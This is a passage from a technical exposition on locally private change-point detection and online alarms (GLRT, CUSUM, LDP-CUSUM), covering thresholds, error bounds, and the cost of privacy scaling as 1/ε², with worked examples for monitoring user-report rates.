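The guarantee assumes that the record contains exactly one change and that the analyst knows the distributions before and after it. If there was no change, the three steps still produce a date, since some candidate always has the highest total. The test can therefore date a change that the analyst already has reason to believe happened, but the date is not evidence that it did.

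*Single and Multiple Change-Point Detection with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to declare a change only if the highest total reaches a threshold T. When both distributions are known, Doob's inequality also gives the threshold. In a record with no change, the running product of the likelihood ratios, taken backward from the last report, is a martingale, so the probability that the highest total reaches T is at most e^−T, however long the record is. A threshold of 3.0 limits the false positive rate to 5%.

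The run of twelve reports doesn't pass this test. Its highest total is 0.55 with the noise and only 2.94 with the true bits. After a real change, each received bit adds 0.042 on average at ε = 1, so the average total takes about 72 reports to reach 3.0.

A test that assumes a single change can misdate a fault that was repaired before the analysis. Suppose the flag rate jumps to 40% for 1,000 reports, engineers repair the fault, and 4,000 more reports arrive at the old rate. At ε = 1, the faulty period adds about 42 to the total and the reports after the repair subtract about 160. The total from the true start of the fault is about −118, so the test will usually choose a date near the end of the record, where the totals are close to zero. The analyst can avoid this by cutting off the record at the repair or by scoring every pair of start and end dates.

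Two rises in a row, as in Anthropic's misrouting bug of 2025, are also a problem because a test for one change can return only one date.

#### When the new rate is not the expected one

A test designed for the wrong new rate can fail completely. With scores designed for a rise from 10% to 40% at ε = 1, the total increases on average after the change only if the true new rate is above about 25%. If the rate rises only to 20%, each report after the change lowers the total by 0.013 on average. After 1,000 such reports, the total from the true change point is about −13, and the estimated date is again near the end of the record.

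A change that is larger than expected does much less harm. If the rate goes to 60% instead of 40%, the total climbs more than twice as fast as planned. Cummings and colleagues simulated such a mismatch under central privacy, with 200 observations and the change in the middle. They designed their test for a rise from 20% to 40%, but the true rise was to 80%. Over 10,000 runs, the test still dated the change well.

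This asymmetry supports the common practice of designing the test for the smallest change that the analyst can justify. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues also recommends this, though for a partly different reason. Under central privacy, a test for a larger change has scores that vary more from report to report, so it needs more added noise. Under local privacy, the choice of scores doesn't affect the noise, because the devices have already added it.

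### Dating a change of unknown size

A provider rarely knows the new rate, and it knows the old one only from past data. For one-bit reports, the natural extension of the GLRT is to estimate the old rate from an earlier stable period, then estimate the new rate and the date of the change together.

For each candidate, the new rate that fits best is simply the share of 1s from that report to the end. If m is the number of those reports, q̂ their share of 1s and q₀ the old received share, the candidate's total becomes

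m · [q̂ · log(q̂/q₀) + (1 − q̂) · log((1 − q̂)/(1 − q₀))].

The part in brackets is the KL divergence between the new share and the old one. To detect only increases, an analyst sets the total to zero whenever q̂ is below q₀. In the twelve-report run, this test also picks report 5, with a total of 0.59. It does much better than the fixed test on the rise from 10% to 20%. After 1,000 reports at the new rate, the total from the true change point is about +5, compared with −13 for the fixed test.

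The extra freedom also makes high totals by chance more likely, especially at the end of the record. If the last three received bits are all 1s, the formula fits a new share of 100% and gives a total of 3.5, although 3% of records with no change end in three 1s by chance. Capping q̂ at 73%, the highest average share that randomized response can produce at ε = 1, lowers the total to 2.5. The analyst can also leave out candidates very close to the end, but will then miss very recent changes.

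#### Setting the threshold by simulation

The simple rule for T no longer applies, because the test now uses the most favorable new rate for each candidate. Its highest total is never lower than that of a test with a fixed new rate (if that rate is within the cap), so it needs a higher threshold to keep the same rate of false positives. That threshold depends on the length of the record, the old rate and the candidates left out, and is easiest to find by simulation.

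Suppose the provider has 10,000 noisy reports from a period without a change and wants to search the next 2,000 for one. The program generates 12,000 true bits at the estimated old rate and flips each with the same probability as the devices do. It then treats the first 10,000 as the history, re-estimates the old rate from them, runs the search on the other 2,000 and records the highest total. It repeats this 10,000 times and sets the threshold at the total that only 5% of the runs exceed. With that many repetitions, the false-positive rate is within about half a percentage point of 5%.

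The simulation has to include the noise, because the totals depend on the received bits. It also has to repeat the estimate of the old rate, because an error in that estimate looks like a small change that lasts for the whole record, and its effect grows with the record's length. If the history understates the received share by one standard error, the total for a candidate at the start of the record rises by about n/(2H), where n is the length of the record and H the length of the history. With a history of 10,000 reports, this is only 0.1 for a record of 2,000, but it is 5 for a record of 100,000, enough to exceed a threshold of 3.0 without any change. A longer record therefore requires a longer history when the rates have to be estimated, although it does not make the date less accurate when they are known.

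Yadav and colleagues' guarantee applies only when the distributions are known, so it does not cover the date this test produces. The analyst can roughly gauge that date's accuracy with a second simulation that places a change at the estimated date and uses the estimated rates before and after it. The spread of the simulated estimates around that date shows how far off the real estimate might be.

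### Published results for unknown distributions

The closest published theory for this case is for central privacy. *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2019) replaces the likelihood ratio with the Mann–Whitney statistic. For each candidate date, the method compares every observation from before the date with every observation from after it, and computes the fraction of pairs in which the earlier observation is larger. On average, this fraction is highest at the true change point if the change tends to make observations smaller, and lowest there if it tends to make them larger. The method therefore requires knowing the direction of the change, but not either distribution. To protect privacy, it adds Laplace noise to each fraction before picking the best one.

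The paper proves that the error does not grow with the length of the record, even when the distributions are unknown. The best earlier guarantee for the non-private version allowed an error proportional to n^(2/3) for n observations. With privacy, the error grows only slightly faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks. This rate relies on adding noise to a statistic of the whole record, so it doesn't carry over to local privacy, where every report has its own noise.

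The analyst does not need to know the distributions, but the method has significant drawbacks. The change must not fall too close to either end of the record, and the proved tolerance depends very strongly on how close it is allowed to be. If the method excludes the first and last 10% of the record, and the change shifts a bell curve by one standard deviation, the constants in the proof give a tolerance of more than ten million observations for a 5% error, even without privacy. The theorem therefore shows that the error stops growing, but it is not useful for choosing a tolerance in practice.

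In simulations with 200 observations, the method found the change point more reliably when the shift or ε was larger. Cummings and colleagues used shifts of one and five standard deviations and values of ε up to 5. The 2018 simulations with known distributions had used shifts of half and one standard deviation and no ε above 1, apart from the baseline without privacy. Cummings and colleagues say the larger values are to be expected, because the problem is harder when the test cannot adapt to the two distributions. They also tried the method on 200 seconds of stock prices with a visible drop, and it lost little accuracy even at small ε. But they treated the method's own answer without noise as the true change point, so this experiment measures only the effect of the noise.

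One-bit reports don't fit the theorem directly, because the proof assumes that, with no change, the earlier observation in a pair is larger exactly half the time. Two bits are often equal, and when 31.5% of the received bits are 1s, the earlier bit is larger in only 22% of pairs. Adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every bit solves this by breaking ties at random. The statistic then averages one half plus half the difference between the share of 1s before the candidate date and the share after it.

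For bits, the Mann–Whitney test compares the same two shares as the GLRT with an unknown new rate, so there is little reason to prefer it. A single number describes a distribution over two values, so the GLRT loses little by having to estimate it. The Mann–Whitney test is more useful for measurements such as conversation length, whose distribution may have any shape. It does not suit unordered categories, such as kinds of complaint, because it needs values that can be ranked. For these, the analyst can extend the GLRT by fitting a new share for every category, but each additional share makes chance patterns easier to fit and raises the threshold further.

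## Calculating the cost of privacy in theory and simulation

The accuracy guarantee for the GLRT depends on the reports only through their Chernoff information, so the simplest way to measure the effect of the privacy noise is to compute that number with and without it. For the rise from 10% to 40%, a true bit has a Chernoff information of 0.068. At ε = 1, the noise reduces this to 0.0103, and the tolerance that guarantees an error probability of at most 5% grows from 54 reports to about 358. The privacy cost factor, which is the number of reports needed with the noise divided by the number needed without it, is therefore 6.6. At 100,000 reports a day, the tolerance grows from 47 seconds to about five minutes.

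A simple approximation explains most of this loss. When the shares before and after a change are fairly close,

Chernoff information ≈ (q₁ − q₀)²/(8q(1 − q)),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two shares and q lies between them. Randomized response multiplies the difference between the shares by c = tanh(ε/2), so it multiplies the squared difference by c². At ε = 1, c² is 0.214, which accounts for a factor of 4.7. Most of the remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the noise also moves both shares toward 50%. The product q(1 − q) is largest there, so chance variation hides a given difference more effectively.

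For small ε, tanh(ε/2) is close to ε/2, so c² is close to ε²/4. Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the cost.

### A limit on every mechanism

Another mechanism might lose less than randomized response does. To rule out large improvements, Yadav and colleagues derive a limit that applies to every way of adding the noise, using a strong form of the data processing inequality.

Under the ordinary data processing inequality, applying the same random procedure to data from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the inequality for f-divergences, a family of measures that includes total variation distance and KL divergence. It also defines a procedure's contraction coefficient, which is the largest fraction of a divergence that can remain after the procedure is applied, across all pairs of input distributions. A data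 processing inequality is called strong when this fraction is below 1.

For local privacy, Yadav and colleagues use a 2024 theorem by Shahab Asoodeh and Huanyu Zhang, which implies that no ε-locally private mechanism preserves more than a fraction c² of certain f-divergences. Chernoff information is not an f-divergence, but for any fixed weight λ, 1 minus the overlap sum in its formula is one that the theorem covers. Without noise, the smallest overlap sum in the example is 0.934, which is 0.066 below 1. At ε = 1, at most 21.4% of that gap, or 0.014, can remain, so the Chernoff information of a noisy report cannot exceed 0.0141. In general, a noisy report's Chernoff information cannot exceed c² times its value without noise.

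Randomized response achieves 0.0103, and no locally private mechanism does better on a single bit, so the general limit is about 37% too high in this case. The limit is higher because it also covers the pairs of distributions that lose the least, such as two shares close to 50%. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) shows that restricting the possible distributions increases the contraction for many divergences. A builder who knows something about the traffic in advance can therefore prove that the loss is larger than the general limit implies.

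There is a second limit, which uses total variation distance (written δ here). Take any possible report, and let u be the lowest probability with which any true value produces it. The privacy guarantee caps the highest such probability at e^ε·u. If a fraction δ of conversations moves to other values, the probability of the report can therefore change by at most δ(e^ε − 1)u. Since the probability is never below u, no report can be more than

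1 + (e^ε − 1)·δ

times as likely after the change as before it. At ε = 1, this gives 1.52 for the example, compared with 1.44 for a received 1 under randomized response.

*The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) had already proved inequalities of this kind, in which the total variation distance of the raw data limits other divergences of the noisy data. Under strong privacy, evidence therefore depends mainly on how many conversations change. A category that becomes a hundred times as common provides little evidence if it still accounts for few conversations.

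#### From one report to the whole record

The limit on a single report leads to a limit on how accurately anyone can date a change. The argument is the same as without privacy, except that each of the 2α + 1 reports between neighboring change points now contributes at most c² times the original Chernoff information. Adding up the contributions gives a worst-case error probability of at least

(1 − 1/M) · exp(−(2α + 1) · c² · I − ½ · min(ε, S/2) · √(2α + 1)).

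Here I is the Chernoff information without noise, M is again the number of possible change points in the row, and S is the gap between the highest and lowest scores of a true report (1.79 in the example). The bound holds even if every device uses a different mechanism, as long as the mechanisms are non-interactive, meaning that no device adjusts its noise in response to what other devices have sent.

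For a record of 2,000 reports at ε = 1 and a tolerance of 54, a sharper version of this formula in the same paper gives a minimum error of 2.6%. For single bits, a direct calculation gives a higher minimum. The analyst must decide whether 109 noisy bits came from before or after the change, and the best rule is to answer "after" if at least 42 of them are 1s. This rule is wrong for about 7% of batches from before the change and 6% from after it, so no method can keep its worst-case error below about 13%. With the true bits, the GLRT guarantees an error of at most 5% at the same tolerance, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable here, however good the mechanism and the analysis are.

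### What the two mechanisms guarantee

Yadav and colleagues also give versions of the GLRT's guarantee that need only a few properties of the original distributions, not the Chernoff information of the noisy reports. For the binary mechanism, the probability of missing the true change point by more than α reports is again at most 2x(1 − x/2), now with

x = exp(−(α + 1) · c² · δ²/2).

The same formula holds for aggregated randomized response with r groups if c is replaced by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + r − 1), the factor by which that mechanism shrinks a change in a group's share. This factor equals c for two groups and is smaller than c for more, which is why the binary mechanism does better under this bound when ε is small.

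These formulas simplify slightly stronger ones, which use √(1 − c²δ²) in place of exp(−c²δ²/2). For the rise from 10% to 40% at ε = 1, the stronger version gives a 5% error at a tolerance of about 379 reports, close to the 358 from the exact Chernoff information. In the example with four categories whose shares reverse, where δ is 0.6, the stronger version gives about 92 reports for the binary mechanism, the same as the exact calculation. For aggregated randomized response, it gives about 222, compared with 160 from the exact calculation.

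When there is little noise, total variation distance is a poor summary because it doesn't distinguish a category that doubles from a new one. The full theorems therefore include a second bound based on the squared Hellinger distance, which is 1 minus the overlap sum at λ = ½, and use the better of the two. In the 10%-to-40% example, the second bound for aggregated randomized response approaches exp(−(α + 1) · 0.067) as ε grows. Its rate of 0.067 is almost the noise-free rate of 0.068, while total variation alone would give only 0.047.

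### How large the true cost can be

The factor of 6.6 comes from comparing two guarantees for one test. Neither guarantee is exact, and other methods might do better, so the ratio could be misleading. The main theorem in the paper's October 2026 revision compares the best possible methods instead.

It does this through error exponents. An error exponent is the rate at which the logarithm of the worst-case error probability falls for each extra report of tolerance, when the analyst uses the best possible method. The definition takes the tolerance to be very large, but still a tiny fraction of the record. Yadav and colleagues define the cost of privacy as the exponent without privacy divided by the exponent with it, and prove that

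max(1, 1/(2c²)) ≤ cost ≤ 4I/(c²δ²).

The proof combines four bounds. Without privacy, the best exponent is at least I, which the GLRT achieves, and at most 2I. With privacy, it is at least c²δ²/2, which the binary mechanism achieves, and at most 2c²I, the limit for every mechanism. Dividing the smallest possible exponent without privacy by the largest with it gives the lower limit on the cost, 1/(2c²). Dividing the largest without privacy by the smallest with it gives the upper limit. The cost also cannot be below 1, since an analyst with the raw data could always add the noise and then use the private method.

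For the rise from 10% to 40%, the results are:

| ε | Chernoff information per report | Tolerance guaranteed at 5% error | Ratio of the guarantees | Theorem's range for the best exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.068 | 54 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0.050 | 73 | 1.3 | 1 to 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 to 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.0103 | 358 | 6.6 | 2.3 to 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.0027 | 1,340 | 25 | 8.3 to 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.00011 | 33,000 | 600 | 200 to 1,200 |

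The range at ε = 1 is wide because each exponent is known only to within a constant factor. It is slightly narrower for one-bit reports, because randomized response is the best mechanism for a single bit. The private exponent is then between 0.0103 and twice that, and the cost is between 3.3 and 13. The cost is exactly 6.6 if the best exponent is the same multiple of the Chernoff information with and without noise, but the theorems don't establish that it is.

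When ε is at most 1, the paper has another lower limit on the cost, 4I/((e^ε − 1)²δ²). In the example, this limit is weaker than 1/(2c²) at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 it raises the bottom of the range from 200 to about 270. The upper limit is (e^ε + 1)² times the new lower limit, a factor that is below 14 and approaches 4 as ε shrinks. So under strong privacy the cost is proportional to I/(ε²δ²), up to a factor that stays within fixed limits for all pairs of distributions.

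#### The constant depends on the change

For a fixed pair of distributions, I and δ don't change with ε, so the cost grows as 1/ε². The paper's abstract and conclusion emphasize this law. The cost at ε = 1 isn't a factor of about five for every monitor, because I/δ² can vary widely.

At ε = 1, the ratio of the guarantees is 4.7 for a rise from 45% to 55% and 7.8 for a rise from 10% to 95%. With the binary mechanism, the ratio is 8.2 for the four-category reversal and 9.6 for a count whose rate rises from 1 to 4. These changes all affect at least a tenth of the reports, and the cost stays between about 5 and 10. Under the same law, the cost can be far higher for rare signals, because I/δ² is 0.75 for a rise from 10% to 40% but about 56 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.4%.

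#### A different method with the same scaling

An appendix to the paper compares the GLRT with a method that divides the record into blocks. A locally private test labels each block "before" or "after", with an error probability of at most one third, and the analyst picks the split that best matches the labels. For ε up to 1, this method's exponent is also proportional to ε²δ², so the 1/ε² law does not depend on using the GLRT.

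In practice, the GLRT is more convenient than the block method, which can place a change only at the edge of a block and requires someone to choose the block length. The block method's guarantee also contains constants that the theory doesn't specify, and reducing a whole block to one label may discard information.

### What the simulations measured

Yadav and colleagues tested their methods on artificial records of 2,000 reports with a change at report 1,000. For each setting they generated 10,000 records, added the noise, ran the GLRT and counted how often the estimated change point was off by more than the tolerance. With that many runs, the standard error of each measured probability is at most half a percentage point.

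The main experiments use a Poisson count, restricted to values from 0 to 10, whose rate rises from 1 to 4. The appendices add several other kinds of data:

- single bits, with the share of 1s rising from 10% to 40% or 95%;
- the number of successes in five trials, with the success rate rising from 20% to 40% or 60%;
- truncated geometric counts, with the parameter rising from 0.2 to 0.4 or 0.8;
- the four-category reversal;
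- bell-curve measurements with a variance of 5, whose mean rises from 0 to 5.

The private methods work only on a finite number of categories, so the experiment rounds each measurement in the bell-curve data to one of ten levels, chosen to represent an equal mixture of the old and new distributions. Without privacy, the GLRT estimated the time of the change about as accurately from the rounded values as from the originals. Choosing the levels this way requires knowing both distributions, so a builder who doesn't know what the change will look like could not do it.

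The simulations confirm that the binary mechanism makes fewer errors at small ε and aggregated randomized response makes fewer at large ε. For single bits, the two mechanisms are identical and perform alike. The paper shows the crossing points only as curves, at a tolerance of five reports, but Chernoff information gives a good idea of where to expect them. In the main Poisson example, it is 0.30 for the binary mechanism and 0.26 for aggregated randomized response at ε = 4, and 0.32 and 0.36 at ε = 5. The two values are equal near ε = 4.5, whereas in the four-category example they are equal near ε = 2.5. The rule of thumb based on the error bounds puts the switch at ε ≈ 2.8, which is too early for the Poisson data.

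#### How loose the guarantees are

The guarantees are nearly useless at small tolerances. For the Poisson example with the binary mechanism at ε = 1, the guaranteed upper bound on the error probability is 93% at a tolerance of five reports. The simulation is therefore much better evidence of what happens at that tolerance.

The guarantees become more useful as the tolerance grows, but they remain conservative. For the 10%-to-40% change at ε = 1, the guaranteed tolerance for a 5% error is 358 reports. A standard approximation, which treats the running total of scores as a continuous random walk, puts the tolerance the GLRT needs at roughly 130. The guarantee without noise is conservative for the same reason, so the ratio between the guarantees with and without noise is probably more reliable than either number. A builder who needs the actual tolerance is better off simulating it, which takes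 little computing power. All the paper's experiments ran on an Apple laptop chip.

The theory also limits how much a better method could improve on the binary mechanism. For ε up to 1, the binary mechanism's guaranteed exponent is within a factor of 7 of the best possible private exponent, whatever the two distributions are, and the factor approaches 2 as ε shrinks. The real gap may be smaller, because this compares a guarantee with a limit.

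The short records limit what the experiments can show about strong privacy. For the 10%-to-40% change at ε = 0.5, guaranteeing an error probability of at most 5% would take a tolerance of about 1,340 reports. The record has only 1,000 reports on each side of the change, and a tolerance just under 1,000 guarantees only that the error probability is at most about 12%. At ε = 0.1, the required tolerance is more than sixteen times the length of the entire record. Also, 10,000 runs are too few to measure error probabilities far below 1%, and the theorem about exponents concerns tolerances so large that errors are extremely rare.

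All the data are synthetic and exactly satisfy the theory's assumptions. The simulated changes are also large. The smallest rise in a one-bit signal is 30 percentage points, and every such signal starts at 10% or higher. The experiments are good evidence that the methods work as designed on such changes, but they don't test cases where the signal is rare or the analyst's model is wrong.

### When the signal itself becomes sparse

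The 1/ε² law applies when the two distributions stay fixed as ε shrinks. Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *Network change point localisation under local differential privacy*, study a problem where the signal can also become sparse. Their data are a sequence of network snapshots, each recording which pairs of nodes are linked, and the goal is to find when the link probabilities changed. In their main setting, each pair of people agrees on one noisy bit that reports whether they are linked.

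Four quantities determine whether this is possible. Let n be the number of nodes, Δ the smallest number of snapshots between changes, ρ the highest link probability, and κ the size of the change relative to ρ. Without privacy, no method can reliably locate the change if κ²ρnΔ is below some constant. With ε-local privacy for each link, and ε below 1, the corresponding quantity is

κ²ρ²nΔε².

Below this boundary, even the best non-interactive method has a worst-case average error of at least Δ/12, so longer records with the same proportions don't help. Randomized response on every link, combined with a standard search for change points, succeeds at a margin above the boundary that grows only logarithmically, so the simplest mechanism is again close to the best.

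Privacy changes the boundary in two ways. The factor ε² reduces the effective number of snapshots, as in the 1/ε² law. The link probability also enters as ρ² instead of ρ, which makes changes in sparse networks even harder to locate. For a given relative change, the number of snapshots needed rises by a factor of about 1/(ρε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. If no pair has more than a 1% chance of a link, this factor is 400 at ε = 0.5, compared with 4 in a dense network. An analyst could therefore locate some changes in the raw data that no non-interactive method can locate under local privacy.

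Li and colleagues also consider a table of users and products, such as who watched which film, where the guarantee must protect a user's whole row. This is stricter because one ε now covers many bits that may depend on each other. When the number of products is fixed, their method again comes within logarithmic factors of the limit. As the number of products grows, the gap between the proven limit and the method's performance widens, and Li and colleagues leave open how much of that gap the privacy guarantee makes unavoidable.

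## Raising an alarm while reports are arriving

To catch a change as it happens, a monitor needs a score that it can update with every report. The standard one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It scores individual reports the same way as the GLRT. If ℓ is the score of the newest report, the update is

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ℓ),

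starting from zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. On the earlier run of twelve noisy reports, where each 1 scores +0.365 and each 0 scores −0.226, S takes the values 0, 0.36, 0.14, 0, 0.36, 0.14, 0.50, 0.87, 0.64, 0.42, 0.19 and 0.

The reset at zero makes this sum a likelihood ratio test over every possible change point. Suppose the monitor kept a separate total for each candidate, as the GLRT does. A new report would add the same ℓ to every total, so the leading candidate would stay ahead of the other old ones. The only new candidate is that the change has not happened yet, which has a total of zero because there are no reports to score. When the leading total falls below zero, this candidate takes the lead, and the sum starts again with the next report. S is therefore always the highest total over all candidates, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in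 *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. In the run of twelve, S peaks after report 8, and the last reset before that came at report 4. The leading candidate is therefore report 5, which the GLRT also chose.

The reset also prevents a long period without a change from delaying the alarm. Before a change, the average score is −0.040 per report, so without resets the sum would fall to about −4,000 in a day of 100,000 reports. After a change, the sum would take about 95,000 reports to return to zero.

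### From "one false alarm a year" to a threshold

With a threshold of log γ, the average number of reports before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least γ. The detection delay is about log γ divided by the KL divergence between the distributions of received reports before and after the shift. Zhang and colleagues state this for any locally private mechanism that treats every report alike.

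The run-length guarantee can be proved by adding up the likelihood ratios for all candidate change points instead of picking the largest. This sum is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, another common alarm score. While nothing has changed, each ratio averages 1, so after n reports the sum averages n, and the sum minus n is a martingale. If a monitor stops when the sum first reaches γ, the average number of reports by then equals the average value of the sum, which is at least γ. The largest ratio can't exceed the sum, so CUSUM with a threshold of log γ never stops earlier than this monitor.

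The explanation for the delay formula is the same as without noise, except that at ε = 1 the score rises by only 0.042 per report on average. For long run lengths, no other method using the same reports can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay.

To allow one false alarm a year on average, the provider sets γ to a year's worth of reports:

| Reports per day | γ | Threshold | Delay at ε = 1 | Delay in time |
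|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 12.8 | 306 reports | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 36.5 million | 17.4 | 416 reports | 6 minutes |
| 10 million | 3.65 billion | 22.0 | 526 reports | 5 seconds |

Traffic affects the delay measured in time far more than the delay measured in reports. The offline test's threshold of 3.0 would be much too low here, because a monitor that compared its score with 3.0 after every report would raise a false alarm every few hundred reports.

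A threshold of log γ is higher than necessary. If the score behaved like a continuous random walk, the run length with that threshold would be about 30 times γ in this example. A builder who sets the threshold by simulation can therefore lower it by about 3.5, which cuts the delay at 100,000 reports a day from 416 reports to roughly 320.

At that volume, and with the simple threshold of 17.4, the privacy level affects the delay as follows:

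| ε | KL divergence per received report | Delay in reports | Privacy cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.311 | 56 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 78 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 128 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 416 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 1,580 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 38,700 | 690 |

These factors are slightly higher than the one for dating a past change, which was 6.6 at ε = 1, and they also grow as 1/ε². Even at ε = 0.1, the alarm would come after only about nine hours, because the signal is common and the jump is large.

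### LDP-CUSUM

Randomized response followed by CUSUM is already a complete private alarm for one-bit reports. LDP-CUSUM, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, also handles other kinds of data, such as a list of measurements. (*Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) adapts CUSUM to central privacy.) It has three steps:

1. The device checks whether its observation is more likely under the new distribution than under the old one, and records the answer as a bit.
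2. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the bit and sends the result, z.
3. The provider updates CUSUM with the logarithm of the ratio

[(1 − p₁)·exp(−ε|z|) + p₁·exp(−ε|z − 1|)] / [(1 − p₀)·exp(−ε|z|) + p₀·exp(−ε|z − 1|)].

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the bit is 1 before and after the change. The first step is the binary mechanism's grouping with τ = 1. For example, if the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 shifts from 0 to 1, the bit records whether the observation is above 0.5.

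Randomized response would detect the shift slightly sooner, because Laplace noise wastes some of the information in a single bit. For the rise from 10% to 40% at ε = 1, LDP-CUSUM takes about a quarter longer than randomized response to raise an alarm, though the difference disappears as ε shrinks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for long run lengths, the delay of LDP-CUSUM is at most about

log γ / [2δ²(1 − e^(−ε/2))²],

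where δ is again the total variation distance between the raw distributions. They also show that no ε-locally private mechanism can bring the delay below about

log γ / [min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · δ²].

For small ε, these become 2·log γ/(ε²δ²) and log γ/(ε²δ²), which are both of order 1/ε² and differ by a factor of two. This factor comes from a loose step in the proof of the lower bound. The proof uses an inequality that limits the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, then drops one of the two. When ε is small, the two divergences are nearly equal, so each is at most about half the limit. Using this roughly doubles the lower bound, and the two bounds nearly match. LDP-CUSUM is therefore close to the best possible under strong privacy. At ε = 1, the lower bound is much less useful. In the running example, it rules out only delays shorter than the 56 reports needed without noise.

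#### What the experiments compare

The simulations cover shifts in the mean or spread of bell curves, in one, five and ten dimensions, and a shift in the mean of a Laplace distribution. In the main comparisons, ε ranges from 0.5 to 2. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold to an average run length of about 1,000 and averaged the delay over 1,000 simulated runs. The baseline cuts each measurement off at ±K, adds Laplace noise proportional to K, and runs CUSUM on the result. LDP-CUSUM had a substantially shorter delay than the baseline in every setting.

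The baseline is weak, though, because it scores the noisy values as if they were raw data. When the mean of a bell curve shifts from 0 to 1, the baseline gives a report z a score of z − 0.5. With K = 0.8, the cutoff lowers the average report after the change from 1 to 0.507, so the baseline's score rises by only 0.007 per report on average. A baseline that accounted for the cutoff and the noise would do better. The experiments also omit randomized response, the most natural alternative for a single bit.

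In another set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues compare LDP-CUSUM with CUSUM on the raw data and describe the two delays as close. These runs use fairly weak privacy, with ε = 2 for shifts in the mean and ε = 3 for shifts in the covariance. In one of them, the mean rises by half a standard deviation in each of five dimensions. For a run length of 1,000, the paper's delay formula gives about 11 reports without privacy and 42 with it. That is nearly four times as many, though a gap of 31 reports may look small on a graph. At ε = 1 the same formula gives about 110 reports, or 10 times as many as without privacy. The description of the delays as close therefore shouldn't reassure a builder who has a slow stream of reports or wants a smaller ε.

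The case study uses network traffic from a Danmini internet-connected doorbell, recorded during normal operation and while the device was part of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Zhang and colleagues reduced 115 traffic statistics to five components and fitted bell curves to past normal traffic and past attacks of the same type. At ε = 1, the LDP-CUSUM score stayed near zero before the attack and then rose sharply. The baseline's score was already climbing before the attack, which would cause frequent false alarms. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores for this one attack but don't report detection delays. The case study shows that the method can work on real measurements when earlier examples of the same attack are available, but not how quickly it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

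### Three ways to limit false alarms

The run length is the average time to a false alarm. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the actual time approximately follows an exponential distribution when the alarm threshold is high. A monitor with a run length of one year therefore has about a 63% chance of a false alarm in its first year and about an 8% chance in its first month.

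*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) distinguishes three rules for limiting false alarms: a minimum run length (the average number of reports before a false alarm), a maximum probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, and a maximum probability of ever raising one. A monitor can satisfy the first rule and still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. For instance, if each report had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the run length would be a million reports, but the probability of a false alarm would approach 100% as reports kept arriving.

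The rule for a fixed period makes detection only slightly slower than the run-length rule does. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of detectors with threshold γ, the probability of a false alarm within m reports is at most m/γ. The class includes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. CUSUM with threshold log γ never stops earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts, so the bound holds for it too. To keep the risk to at most 5% in the first year, the provider can set γ to twenty years' worth of reports. At 100,000 reports a day and ε = 1, this lengthens the delay from 416 reports to 487.

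The strictest rule limits the total probability of a false alarm over an endless stream, so the monitor needs more evidence to flag later changes. Saha and Ramdas give each candidate change point a share of the allowed probability, with smaller shares for later candidates. If the total is 5% and the change comes after a year of traffic, the delay in the example is about 640 reports. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

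If the normal rate is unknown, the average delay under this rule is infinite. If the rate changes after the first hundred reports, the rest of the stream looks like one that had the new rate from the beginning. The monitor must never raise an alarm on most streams of that kind, so it has some chance of never detecting the change. Theorems for such monitors therefore usually give a delay that holds with high probability instead of an average.

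A run-length rule is usually enough for a provider that investigates each alarm and then restarts the monitor. The stricter rule makes more sense if an alarm triggers something hard to undo, such as withdrawing a model.

### Detecting a change of unknown size

CUSUM requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Like the GLRT with fixed scores, it can miss a rise much smaller than expected. Berrett and Yu assume that both distributions are unknown, and they limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

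In their simplest case, every device holds a number from an interval of length one, such as a bit, and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. After each new report, the provider tries every way of splitting the t reports so far into the first s and the rest, and computes

√(s(t − s)/t) · |average of the first s − average of the rest|.

The square root gives less weight to splits with few reports on one side, because that side's average is unreliable. Berrett and Yu also call this a CUSUM statistic, although it involves no likelihood ratios or resets. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic for any split exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with t. Checking every split takes more computation as reports accumulate, so Berrett and Yu suggest checking only a sparse grid.

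Let κ be the size of the change in the mean, σ a measure of the spread of the raw data, Δ the number of reports before the change, and η the allowed probability of a false alarm. With high probability, the delay is at most of order

(σ² + 4/ε²) · log(Δ/η) / κ².

*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) gives the version without privacy, in which the first factor is just σ². Privacy therefore again increases the delay by a factor that grows as 1/ε² for small ε. Berrett and Yu also prove that no locally private method can achieve a delay below order σ²·log(1/η)/(ε²κ²), even if devices adjust their noise in response to earlier reports.

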